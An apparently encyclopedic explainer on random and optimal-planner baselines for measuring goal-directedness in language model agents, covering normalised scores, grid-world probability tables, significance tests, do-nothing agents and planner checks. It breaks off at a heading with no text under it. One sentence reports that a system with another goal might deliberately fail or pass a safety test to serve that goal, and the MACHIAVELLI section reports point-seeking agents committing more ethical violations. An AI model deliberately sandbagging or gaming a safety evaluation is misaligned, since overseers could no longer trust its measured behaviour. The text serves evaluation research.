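# Optimal-planner and random baselines in goal-directedness tests of language model agents

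## What a reference policy is and why a success rate needs one

In a language model agent, software repeatedly describes a situation to a language model in text, the model replies with an action, and the software carries it out. Researchers want to know how far such an agent pursues the goal it is given, a property they call goal-directedness. Much of the interest comes from AI safety. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that an AI system would resort to unethical or unsafe means towards a long-term goal only if it were excessively goal-directed. They add that developers who want more autonomous agents also have reason to measure goal-directedness.

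The raw result of such a test is usually a success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent reaches the goal. This number means little on its own. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts. That is only slightly better than tossing a coin if the task is to pick the right one of two unmarked doors, but it is close to perfect play if the task is a card game in which a third of the deals are unwinnable, since no player can then win more than about 67%.

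A reference policy is a decision rule that the evaluator runs on the same task as the agent, under the same conditions, for comparison. The two standard kinds are the random baseline and the planning oracle. A random baseline ignores the goal, usually by picking every action with equal probability, and its result is the floor. A planning oracle is a search or planning program that solves the task optimally or nearly so, and its result is the ceiling.

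### The terms, on a small grid

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by acting and collecting rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, divides a task into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. The agent selects an action, and the environment responds with a new situation and a number called the reward.

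A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one attempt. A Markov decision process is a task in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. It has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ that can make later rewards count for less.

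For example, an agent could be placed in a three-by-three grid with no inner walls. It starts at S, in the top left corner, and the goal G is in the bottom right.

```
S . .
. . .
. . G
```

The states are the nine cells. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a move into the edge leaves the agent where it is but still uses a step. Transitions are deterministic. The shortest path takes four steps, two to the right and two down, and since these can come in any order, there are six shortest paths. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, with no discount. The return of an attempt is therefore 1 or 0, and the average return over many attempts is the success rate. In tasks that award points along the way, the average return and the success rate differ, and evaluators use the return.

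*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B under the same movement rules on larger grids. These grids were seven to fifteen cells a side, and most had walls.

A test also needs a step limit, the number of actions after which an unfinished attempt counts as a failure. Arghal and colleagues set theirs at one and a half times the length of the shortest path, mainly to cut off attempts in which the model kept moving back and forth between the same cells. On the small grid, that rule would allow six steps. The limit matters because it changes the success rate expected by chance. An agent that moves at random reaches the far corner in about 2% of attempts with a limit of four steps and about 60% with a limit of twenty-five, so a model that succeeds 60% of the time is far above chance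 under the first limit but no better than chance under the second.

### The normalised score

Evaluators often fold the agent's result and the two references into one number:

normalised score = (agent − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Each term is an average return or a success rate, and all three must come from the same task with the same rewards and step limit. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as the random policy, and 1 means it matched the planner. On the grid with four steps allowed, the random policy's success rate is about 0.02 and the planner's is 1, so an agent with a 60% success rate scores (0.60 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or about 0.59.

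The formula is older than language model agents, and its best-known use was in Atari video games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) gave researchers a common way to run learning programs on hundreds of these games. Each game counts points in its own way, so they tried more than one scale for comparing results across games. On one scale, a value above 1 meant that a program had beaten a set of simple baseline policies. For another, they took the end points from the competing programs' own results, so every value fell between 0 and 1.

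The lasting convention for normalising scores began with the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image. Its developers published two scores for each game, one from a random player and one from a professional human player, and later researchers set the random player at 0% and the human at 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses those scores as fixed references, and the scores it lists show why normalising is needed. In *Crazy Climber* the random player averages 10,780.5 points and the human 35,829.4, while in *Q\*bert* the random player averages 163.9 and the human 13,455. A program with 11,000 points would therefore score about 1% in *Crazy Climber* and 82% in *Q\*bert*.

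The weak part of the Atari convention was its upper reference point, because "human level" meant one particular set of human scores. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) looked at Rainbow, a successor of the deep Q-network whose median score across the games was about 200%, or twice human level. When they replaced the usual human scores with human world records, Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, with no change to the program or its play. The comparison is a little unfair, since people set those records over several hours and Rainbow's games stopped after thirty minutes. But the time limit explains little of the gap. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, lifting the limit raised its median only from 2.61% to 2.83%.

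Tests of language model agents can avoid that trouble when a program can solve the task. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) scores agents on 37 grid-world tasks by the formula above, with a solver built for each task as the ceiling. Berseth describes the score as the analogue of the human-normalised Atari score. GPT-5 mini, a language model with no training on the tasks, scored 0.309 overall. That figure has a clearer meaning than Rainbow's 200%, at least on the tasks where the solver is close to optimal, which Berseth says is most of them.

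### Three things called goal-directedness

The score described so far measures success at a task. Whether it also measures goal-directedness depends on what that word means, and authors use it in at least three senses that require different reference policies.

"Goal-directedness" often means doing well at the goal. In this sense, an agent is more goal-directed the closer it comes to what the best possible policy would achieve, whatever the reason for any shortfall. A model that does worse because it cannot read a map is therefore less goal-directed than one that can. The references are the two already described, with random choice as the lower one and an optimal planner as the upper one.

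Everitt and colleagues reject that usage and define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Their floor is still a policy that acts uniformly at random, but their ceiling is the return that the tested agent would get if it fully used the abilities it has shown on smaller subtasks. An agent with modest abilities can therefore get a perfect score on a task it solves imperfectly, as long as it uses those abilities fully.

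*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Its standard example is a mouse in a grid with a piece of cheese. The mouse is goal-directed towards the cheese to the extent that assuming it wants the cheese predicts its moves better than assuming it moves uniformly at random. Here the random policy serves as a rival prediction of the mouse's moves, and how often it would find the cheese doesn't matter. The method compares this prediction with those from a family of models of a cheese-seeking mouse at every level of competence, so it does not assume that only a perfect planner can have a goal.

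The same agent can score low under one of these definitions and high under another. An agent on the grid that steers away from the goal corner at every move never succeeds, so its normalised score is below the floor. Yet its moves depend systematically on the goal, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure can rate such an agent as highly as one that heads straight for the goal. Two evaluators may therefore agree on what this agent does, but one reports "low goal-directedness" and the other "high" because they use different definitions.

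Everitt and colleagues list the work of MacDermott and colleagues among the approaches that ignore differences in capability, although Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers. The criticism is partly fair. MacDermott and colleagues' measure allows for every level of competence, so a clumsy mouse can still count as wanting cheese. But a mouse so clumsy that its moves look random will score near zero however much it wants the cheese.

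### When an agent cannot, and when it does not try

This problem affects any test that infers goals from results. Suppose two agents each reach the corner in 60% of attempts when allowed four steps. The first tries to reach the goal every time but confuses left and right in two attempts out of five. The second can navigate the grid without mistakes but stops halfway in two attempts out of five. Both have a normalised score of 0.59, although only the second failed to pursue the goal.

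The references do not distinguish these agents because both depend only on the task. The floor is what chance achieves on this grid and the ceiling is what perfect play achieves, whatever the agent under test is able to do. Normalising therefore adjusts the score for the task's difficulty but not for the agent's ability. That is appropriate for measuring how well an agent does, but in a test of whether it tries, ability is a confounder, a second cause that produces the same result as the one under study.

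Arghal and colleagues name this as the first difficulty of purely behavioural tests, and their results show how it arises. GPT-OSS-20B chose fewer optimal moves as the grids got larger and the walls denser, although the instruction to reach the goal stayed the same. There is little reason to expect a larger maze to make a model less goal-directed, so the decline probably reflects the limits of its ability.

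That reading is plausible but unreliable. Everitt and colleagues, who queried their models in March and April 2025, found that most of them estimated a block's height fairly well when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one step in a larger building task. In the larger task, the models took fewer measurements of each block. They had the ability but did not use it, and the longer text they had to process did not account for the drop. Performance can therefore fall as tasks grow either because a model lacks the ability or because it does not use it, and the success rate looks the same in both cases. Everitt and colleagues conclude that task performance arguably reveals more about capability than about goal-directedness.

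A low score could have a third cause besides inability and indifference. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with some other goal might deliberately fail a safety test, or behave well in it, because doing so serves that goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, replace the mouse with a stone to show an extreme case of confusing ability with aim. A stone cannot move, so one that craves cheese behaves the same as one that acts at random. On the three-by-three grid, the stone never reaches the goal, while random movement reaches it in about 60% of attempts with a limit of twenty-five steps. The stone's normalised score against the usual random and optimal baselines is therefore about −1.5. Everitt and colleagues interpret negative values of their own measure as "anti-goal-directedness", and that reading would absurdly imply that the stone is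 strongly averse to cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that a ceiling fitted to the agent's own abilities could in theory handle such cases. This does remove the absurd number, but a stone's best possible performance is the same as its random performance. Once both references account for its inability to move, the ceiling therefore equals the floor, and the formula divides zero by zero.

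## Building the random baseline

A policy that ignores the goal can pick at random among all actions or only the legal ones, or it can take no action. An evaluator can also use the tested model itself, with the goal deleted from its instructions. This choice changes the baseline score considerably. On the three-by-three grid with a limit of six steps, a policy that picks at random among all four moves reaches the goal in 8.4% of attempts, while one that picks only among moves that stay on the grid reaches it in 22.2%.

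### Four policies that ignore the goal

The usual random baseline picks uniformly from all actions, without using the rules, the current state or the goal. An agent that beats it chooses better than chance from the same list of actions.

Evaluators sometimes calculate the random baseline without running the random policy they define. In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it can measure the blocks before stacking them. They calculate the baseline by picking two blocks at random and adding their heights, instead of running their uniformly random policy. A policy that chose randomly between measuring and stacking would waste many steps and might never finish a tower.

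The shortcut is sensible because the blocks are all between 5 and 10 cm high. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest two out of three make 16.25 cm. If the baseline were a height of zero, an agent that stacked two blocks without measuring anything would get over 90% of a perfect score on average. Using a finished random tower as the baseline means the comparison measures how well the model picks its blocks.

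A second option is to pick uniformly among legal actions only, which builds the rules into the random policy. Whether that is fair depends on the harness, meaning the prompt, memory and action-parsing software through which the model acts. If the prompt lists the legal moves at every step, the random policy should choose from that list. Otherwise the evaluator credits the model with knowledge that the list supplied. In the grids of Arghal and colleagues, a model can waste a step by walking into a wall, so the matching baseline is a random policy that can also walk into walls.

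The do-nothing agent stops immediately or returns an empty reply. It always fails on the grid. It is more useful in tasks where the agent writes free text or computer commands, because random characters would almost never form a valid command, so a random agent would in effect do nothing too. Running the do-nothing agent shows whether the grader gives credit for leaving everything unchanged.

The last option keeps the model and the harness and removes only the goal. This matters because language models have habits that a uniform policy lacks. Arghal and colleagues put a key in a grid that had no door to open. GPT-OSS-20B still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared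 with 75.5% in a matching grid without the key. A model without a goal would presumably show the same habits, so any remaining difference between its behavior and that of the model with a goal comes from the instruction.

Removing a goal is hard because the map still shows a cell marked G, and a model that has seen many maze puzzles in training may walk there without being told to. The baseline score would then be high, which would show that the instruction added little, not that the model had no goal. The model may instead ask what it is supposed to do, which would make this baseline equivalent to the do-nothing agent. An evaluator would at least have to relabel the cell and delete any mention of success from the harness. Everitt and colleagues ran a related test by adding motivational prompts, which helped only somewhat. But their models still had the goal, so the comparison measures the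 effect of encouragement and not the effect of the goal.

| Baseline | What it shares with the agent | What the comparison tells an evaluator | Success on the grid, six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all actions | Task, action list, step limit | Whether the agent chooses better than blind picks | 8.4% |
| Uniform over legal actions | The same, plus knowledge of which actions are possible | Whether it does more than avoid illegal moves | 22.2% |
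| Do nothing | Starting state, grader | Whether the grader gives credit for no work | 0% |
| Same model, goal removed | Model, habits, harness | Whether stating the goal changes the result | Depends on the model |

### The floor on the grid, step by step

For a small task, an evaluator can calculate the random floor exactly. Once the policy is fixed, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, in which the current state alone sets the odds of the next one. The grid is symmetrical about the diagonal from start to goal, so cells that mirror each other have the same chance of success and can share a letter:

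```
S a b
a c d
b d G
```

S(k) is the probability that a random walker starting at S reaches the goal within k steps, and likewise for the other letters. The goal's value is 1 for every k, and every other cell's value is 0 when k = 0. For k ≥ 1, the value of a non-goal cell is the average of the values, with k − 1 steps left, of the four places where the next move could land.

From S, for example, up and left run into the edge and leave the walker at S, while right and down both lead to an "a" cell. The full set of equations for moves chosen uniformly from all four is:

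- S(k) = ½ S(k−1) + ½ a(k−1)
- a(k) = ¼ [S(k−1) + a(k−1) + b(k−1) + c(k−1)]
- b(k) = ½ b(k−1) + ¼ a(k−1) + ¼ d(k−1)
- c(k) = ½ a(k−1) + ½ d(k−1)
- d(k) = ¼ [b(k−1) + c(k−1) + d(k−1) + 1]

The 1 in the last line is the move that enters the goal. Starting from zeros and applying the equations six times gives these probabilities, in per cent:

| Steps allowed | S | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
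| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 31.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.7 | 10.9 | 15.6 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 21.1 | 41.0 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 11.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 44.5 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 15.4 | 24.2 | 28.2 | 47.3 |

The value for four steps is easy to check by hand. Only the six shortest paths reach the goal in four moves, and the walker takes each with probability (¼)⁴, or 1 in 256. Its chance of reaching the goal is therefore 6/256, or 2.3%.

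Restricting the policy to legal moves changes the weights. From S, both legal moves lead to an "a" cell, so S(k) = a(k−1). From an "a" or a "d" cell the walker has three moves with probability ⅓ each, and from a "b" cell it has two with probability ½ each. The same procedure now gives 11.1% for four steps and 22.2% for six. A fifth step adds nothing, because every move now changes the distance to the goal by exactly one and the walker can arrive only after an even number of steps.

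The random baseline falls close to zero on larger grids. In an open seven-by-seven grid with start and goal in opposite corners, the shortest path takes 12 steps, and a random walker finds one of the 924 shortest paths about once in 18,000 attempts. Even with the 18 steps that the rule of Arghal and colleagues would allow, its success rate stays well under 1%. One or two successes in thirty attempts would then beat chance, which is a very low bar for a model that can see the whole map.

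When a task is too large to calculate the random policy's success rate with equations, evaluators run the policy many times and take the average. These runs take little compute because they need no calls to a language model, so evaluators can easily do enough of them to get a precise estimate. If the true success rate is 8.4%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 30 attempts and about 0.9 with 1,000. Each version of the task also needs its own baseline, because a single average over easy and hard grids doesn't accurately describe either. Berseth, for instance, sets the zero point separately for each combination of task and difficulty.

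### How many successes beat chance

A model that succeeds more often than the floor may just have been lucky. If a random policy succeeds with probability p, the number of successes in n independent attempts follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of x or more successes is

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from x to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j attempts succeed. The evaluator picks a level in advance, commonly 5%, and says that the model beats chance if a random policy would do as well or better less often than that. The test is one-sided because only high scores count.

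With six steps allowed per attempt on the grid, the random policy gets five or more successes in about 10.4% of thirty-attempt batches and six or more in 3.7%, so the model needs six successes to be distinguished from the random policy. With twenty steps allowed, the random policy's success rate is about 50%, and the model needs 21 successes in thirty attempts.

| Step limit | Random success, all four moves | Successes in 30 needed to beat it | Random success, legal moves only |
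|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 3 | 11.1% |
| 6 | 8.4% | 6 | 22.2% |
| 8 | 15.5% | 9 | 32.1% |
| 16 | 40.7% | 18 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 50.5% | 21 | 70.0% |

The choice of random baseline can change whether a model appears to do better than chance. Six successes in thirty (20%) beats a policy that picks among all four moves, but falls below the 22.2% of a policy that picks only among legal moves, which avoid the edges. Against the legal-moves policy, the model would need 12 successes. With a limit of twenty steps, 21 successes beat the all-moves policy but only equal the legal-moves policy's average.

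The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but a language model's attempts often aren't. If a model answers the same prompt the same way every time, thirty successes are no stronger evidence than one. Randomness in the model's sampling only partly solves this. Arghal and colleagues ran ten attempts on each of ten grids for every combination of size and wall density, so each hundred attempts covered only ten layouts. If one layout happens to suit the model, all ten attempts on it benefit. Adding more layouts would strengthen such a test more than adding attempts on the same ones.

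### When doing nothing passes the test

A do-nothing agent is a useful baseline because it can score well. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran one on tau-bench, a test in which a language model handles customers' requests under a company's rules. Their agent returned immediately without looking anything up, yet it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

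Tau-bench compares the airline's database after the conversation with the state it should be in, and for some tasks it also checks that the replies contain a required piece of text. Some requests are deliberately impossible to grant. For example, a customer may want to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. The correct final database is then the same as the initial one, and the task requires no particular text, so an agent that does nothing passes.

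Tau-bench can require an agent to succeed in every one of several attempts. This is meant to be a stricter standard, but the do-nothing agent still scores 38% because it does the same thing each time. Zhu and colleagues also tried an agent that printed all the data it could reach. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, since a few tasks require only a piece of text that appears somewhere in the database.

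These figures affect how to interpret other results on the same tasks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports fourteen model runs on 50 of the airline tasks, all with the same agent software. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but at least seven runs scored below 38%, including GPT-5 at 30%, GPT-4.1 at 16% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%. If the 50 tasks contain the same share of impossible requests, the do-nothing agent would pass 19 of them. DeepSeek R1 passed five, so it must have failed at least 14 tasks that an agent would pass by doing nothing. It probably failed them because it took actions it should have avoided or because the agent software got in its way, so its low score is poor evidence that it cares less about serving customers than a do-nothing program does.

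The 54% success rate amounts to 27 tasks, but up to 19 of those may have needed no action, so only eight successes certainly required any work. Reporting the impossible requests separately is better than dropping them, because refusing a refund that the rules forbid is part of the job, and without such tasks the test would reward agents that agree to every request. The grader should also check that the agent looked up the booking or told the customer why the answer was no.

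Tau-bench gives trivial agents an unusual amount of credit, but the weakness is common. Some tasks in WebArena, a test of agents on websites, have "N/A" as the right answer, and Zhu and colleagues found that the language model grading them accepts an empty reply. They recommend that benchmark developers publish the score of at least one trivial agent. Of the ten benchmarks they examined, only GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, had done so, with results from a search engine.

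### Random play as opponent and as unit

In a two-player game, the random policy can serve as the opponent. *RuleSmith* (2026) uses language models to tune the rules of a small strategy game in which two sides, the Empire and the Nomads, fight on a 7×7 grid. To check that the models played sensibly, it tested two versions of InternVL3.5, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, against an opponent that chose uniformly at random among legal actions. Both versions won every game, whichever side they played.

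Both models had perfect scores against the random opponent, which shows only that they were not choosing moves at random. Those scores cannot be used to rank the models, which are not equally good. When the two played each other, under rules tuned to give two copies of the larger model even odds, the larger model won 81% of games as the Empire and 76% as the Nomads. Against an opponent that followed a few fixed rules of thumb, the models' win rates ranged from 54% to 78%. Human players beat the smaller model in 55 of 60 games and the larger in 48 of 60.

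Even that conclusion applies to the whole harness, not to the model alone. The prompts in *RuleSmith* list the legal actions and include a strategy guide with recommendations for the current situation. If a model's answer is missing or illegal, the game software picks the first legal action in a fixed order: attack, gather resources, move, pass. A model that wrote gibberish on every turn would therefore attack whenever it could, and it might well beat a player who picks at random. The proper baseline for this harness would be that model's win rate.

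MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based games that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, uses random play to scale its harm scores. The games offer choices such as lying, stealing or killing, and the researchers measure how much harm an agent does while pursuing a high score. Some stories offer far more chances to do harm than others, so they compare each agent's harm with a random agent's instead of relying on raw counts. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scoring. It reports each agent's harm as a percentage of the random agent's average over 1,000 playthroughs, so the random agent always scores 100. It reports game points as a share of all the points a game offers.

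On ten of the games, an agent that Mujtaba and colleagues trained purely to collect points scored 162 for ethical violations, 62% more than random play. It also earned about 30% of the available points, compared with 12% for the random agent. Scoring relative to random play works best in this comparison because the agent clearly plays better than chance and does more harm.

A score near 100 is harder to interpret. The random agent picks harmful options about as often as the writers offered them, so a similar score could reflect either moral indifference or a failure to follow the story. An agent built on the small language model LLaMA 2 7B scored 104 for violations but earned just 12.8% of the points, hardly more than the random agent. The simplest explanation is that it barely followed the stories. Violations also add up over a playthrough, so an agent whose games end early will score lower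 even if it picks harmful options at the same rate.

### What a result above or below the floor shows

If an agent reliably beats the uniform floor, its actions depend on some information that helps with the task, but that information may not include the location of the goal. The policy that avoids the edges of the grid uses only the position of the edges, and it beats the all-moves floor at every step limit in the table.

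An agent can also beat the random baseline without planning. Suppose it tosses a coin at each step and moves right on heads and down on tails. With six steps, it reaches the corner whenever it gets at least two heads and two tails, which happens in 50 of the 64 possible sequences, or 78% of attempts. It does this without looking at the map, because the rule already assumes that the goal lies somewhere to the right and below. Simple rules like this one are harder to beat than random play, and an evaluator has to exclude them separately as explanations for a model's score.

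An agent may reach the goal while pursuing something else. If a key lay next to the goal corner, a model drawn to keys would end up close to the goal and often reach it by accident. Of the four baselines, only running the same model without the goal instruction addresses this directly. If the model does much better with the instruction, the instruction made a difference, although the agent may still be following a habit triggered by the word "goal".

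A score at the random baseline is just as ambiguous, because an agent pursuing a different goal can score the same as one with no goal. Mujtaba and colleagues also built agents that chose every action by its predicted harm and ignored points. These agents earned 11.9% of the points on average, the same as random play, but the random agent killed about twice as often as the one steered away from killing.

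An evaluator can show that an agent is worse than chance only if a random policy succeeds often enough for a lower score to be statistically significant. On the grid with six steps allowed, a random policy fails all thirty attempts about 7% of the time, so even an agent that scores zero isn't significantly worse than chance at the 5% level. It would have to fail 34 attempts in a row. With twenty steps allowed, ten or fewer successes in thirty are enough to show that an agent is worse than chance.

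A score reliably below the floor means that something systematic is keeping the agent from the goal, because random play would have done better. Aversion to the goal is one possible cause, but usually not the most likely. Language models get stuck in loops that a random walker would soon leave. Arghal and colleagues' step limit cuts off some back-and-forth movement, and they mention that even leading models backtracked needlessly when they could see only part of a grid. An agent stuck in such a loop never reaches the goal, whatever the step limit. It scores 2 percentage points below random play with a limit of four steps and about 50 below with a limit of twenty, so a longer limit makes it look more averse to the goal even though its behaviour is the same.

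Misreading the map has the same effect. An agent that always confuses left and right pushes against the left edge of the grid whenever it means to go right, so it ends up in the bottom left corner and scores zero every time.

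## Building an optimal planner and comparing actions with it

An evaluator can compute the ceiling with a shortest-path search when each action has only one possible outcome and the evaluator knows all the rules, as on the three-by-three grid. Tasks that involve chance or have very many states need other methods, and for some of them no method finishes in a reasonable time.

### Finding the shortest path

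Breadth-first search is the simplest method. It marks the goal 0, marks every neighbouring cell 1, marks their unmarked neighbours 2, and continues until every reachable cell has a number. On the grid, the result is:

```
4 3 2
3 2 1
2 1 0
```

Each number is the length of the shortest path from that cell to the goal. A move is optimal if it leads to a cell whose number is one lower. Four cells have two optimal moves, right and down, and the other four have one. An evaluator should keep every optimal move. If the program stores only one shortest path, an agent that takes one of the other five will appear to make mistakes.

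A* (pronounced "A star") usually gets there with less searching, and Arghal and colleagues used it to compute their reference policy. It keeps a list of partial paths from the start and always extends the one with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach cell n and h(n) is an estimate, called a heuristic, of the number still needed. A heuristic is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining distance. Arghal and colleagues used the Manhattan distance, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between a cell and the goal. It is admissible because walls can make a path longer but never shorter.

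With an admissible heuristic, A* always finds a shortest path. Let C be the length of the shortest path. Until A* has found such a path, its list always contains the beginning of one, whose f value is at most C because h does not overestimate. A longer path that has reached the goal has h = 0, so its f value is its full length, which is more than C. A* takes the path with the lowest f value first, so it finishes a shortest path before it accepts a longer one.

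A* can lose its guarantee of finding a shortest path when someone changes the task, and it won't report an error. For example, if an evaluator adds a teleporter that carries the agent across the grid in one step, the Manhattan distance overestimates the remaining steps for some cells, and A* may return a path that isn't the shortest.

### Chance outcomes and the meaning of "optimal"

If the outcome of a move is uncertain, no single path is best, and the evaluator needs the best action for every state. Value iteration finds it. Let V(s, k) be the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from state s with k steps left. The starting values are the same as for the random floor, and for larger k

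V(s, k) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′, k−1), summed over s′.

Value iteration takes the best of the four moves at each step, where the random floor took their average.

Suppose the goal is four moves away and each move has a 20% chance of failing and leaving the agent where it is. The best policy still heads for the goal at every step, but it succeeds in only 41% of attempts with a limit of four steps and 90% with a limit of six. An agent that succeeds in 90% of six-step attempts is therefore doing as well as the best policy, and measuring it against 100% would understate its performance.

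Which actions are optimal also depends on what the planner maximises. An agent that never slips and has six steps can walk into the wall twice at the start and still be certain to arrive. All six moves are optimal if the planner maximises the chance of arriving within the limit, but two are errors if it minimises steps. The choice of planner should follow from the agent's instructions. Arghal and colleagues told the model to use as few steps as possible, so the shortest path was the right standard. If an agent is told only to reach the goal, a detour that still gets it there in time is not evidence that it neglects the goal.

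### Larger tasks and planners that run out of time

Many planning tasks describe a state as a list of facts, such as "block 3 is on the table", and an action as a rule that requires some facts and changes others. Classical planners are general-purpose programs that read such a description and search for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. An optimal planner guarantees the shortest plan, while a satisficing planner returns any valid plan it finds, which is faster but may give a longer plan.

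Optimal planners often fail to finish. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) ran A* with a strong admissible heuristic on large Blocksworld problems, in which a robot hand rearranges towers of blocks. A* solved none of them within a sixty-second limit. They instead calculated the length of the shortest plan with a formula that counts two actions to remove each block covering a needed block, and two to place each needed block after the bottom one. In one problem, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Block 3 has seven blocks on top of it and block 16 has three, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions. The formula works because they arranged the blocks so that the towers never interfere with each other.

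When neither exact search nor a formula is available, an evaluator can run a search with a fixed budget, but its result is no longer an upper bound on performance. *TAPE* (Pan, 2026) tested reinforcement-learning agents, not language models, on a row of 32 cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step the agent flips one cell, and a hidden rule then updates the whole row. The agent has 32 steps to turn every cell to 0. Pan gave the reference planner the rule. At each step, the planner simulated 512 candidate sequences of eight flips and made the first flip of the best one. It succeeded in 18.7% of attempts.

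Besides raw success rates, Pan uses a score that expresses an agent's success rate as a percentage of the planner's. One agent that had to work out the rule as it went along succeeded in 20.15% of attempts, a score of about 108. The score is misleading on a smaller version with 16 cells and 16 steps. An agent trained on a single rule succeeded in 95% of attempts under one chaotic rule and 94% under another, while the planner succeeded in 10% and 5%, which would give scores of 950 and 1,880. Pan found that the goal was reachable under every rule at this size, so the planner's low results came from its short search.

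The planner's success rate also varied between runs. When Pan ran the planner once on each of thirty held-out rules, it succeeded twice, or 6.7%. With that rate as the reference, the agent with 20.15% would score about 300 instead of 108. Pan states that the planner is a reference with a limited budget, not an upper bound. An evaluator who uses such a planner should at least increase the budget until the planner's result stops improving.

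A planner that finishes its search can also fail as a ceiling if it solves a different problem from the one being scored. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), agents draw a path through a puzzle with rules about where the path may go. The A* reference finds the shortest path to the exit but ignores the rules. It reached the exit every time but solved only 6.4% of the puzzles, compared with 2.4% for a random walk and 16.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. On a scale where the random walk scores 0 and A* scores 1, the model would score 3.4 for solved puzzles. A* works well as a ceiling for reaching the exit, which the model did in 85% of puzzles.

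### Checking the planner for errors

Evaluators check the planner before they test any model, because an error in it affects every score calculated from it. *DetourBench* (2026) has a thorough procedure for this. Its tasks are simulated workflows in which an agent opens records one at a time until it can make a decision. Breadth-first search finds the smallest number of record accesses that leads to success, using a full map of the records that the agent doesn't have.

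The developers replayed each shortest solution in the environment the models used, which confirmed that it works. No shorter solution exists, because the search covers every state an agent could reach. To check that the routes need the records on them, the developers also deleted each of the 314 steps on the shortest routes, one at a time, and reran the search. The goal became unreachable in 309 cases. In the other five, another step could replace the deleted one. In one of those tasks, for instance, the minimum rose from 9 accesses to 10. Deleting a step can never make the shortest route shorter, so a lower minimum would have revealed a bug.

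Other checks take almost no effort. Two independent programs, such as breadth-first search and A*, should find the same minimum number of steps on small cases, and on an open grid both should match the Manhattan distance. The planner can also be checked against the agent's own attempts. If the steps an agent has taken plus the minimum it still needs total less than the minimum from the start, the planner or the environment is wrong.

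### The grid study of Arghal and colleagues

Arghal and colleagues built their grids with MiniGrid, a software library of grid tasks. They generated 300 grids across five sizes and six wall densities, from 0 (no inner walls) to 1 (a maze without loops), and ran 3,000 attempts in all. The model saw the whole grid as text before every move and replied with one of four directions.

Their main measure was per-action accuracy, the share of an attempt's moves that an optimal planner could also have made in the same cell. If the attempt has T moves, then

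accuracy = (number of moves that are optimal in the cell where the agent makes them) / T,

and they averaged this over attempts and grids. Any optimal move counts as correct, so ties cause no trouble. Accuracy fell as the grids got larger:

| Cells per side | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action accuracy | 97.3% | 95.2% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

It fell further as the walls got denser:

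| Wall density | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action accuracy | 100% | 94.5% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 66.6% |

Accuracy also fell steadily with distance from the goal, up to about twenty steps. Once Arghal and colleagues accounted for grid size and density, distance mattered mainly on the larger grids.

The perfect score on open grids shows that the model read the map and headed for the goal when nothing was in the way. The errors appeared when it had to find a way around walls. Low reasoning effort probably made them more frequent. Arghal and colleagues used that setting because at higher effort the model failed to finish its reasoning on large, dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The figures may therefore understate what the model could do with longer reasoning.

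### What random play scores on the same measures

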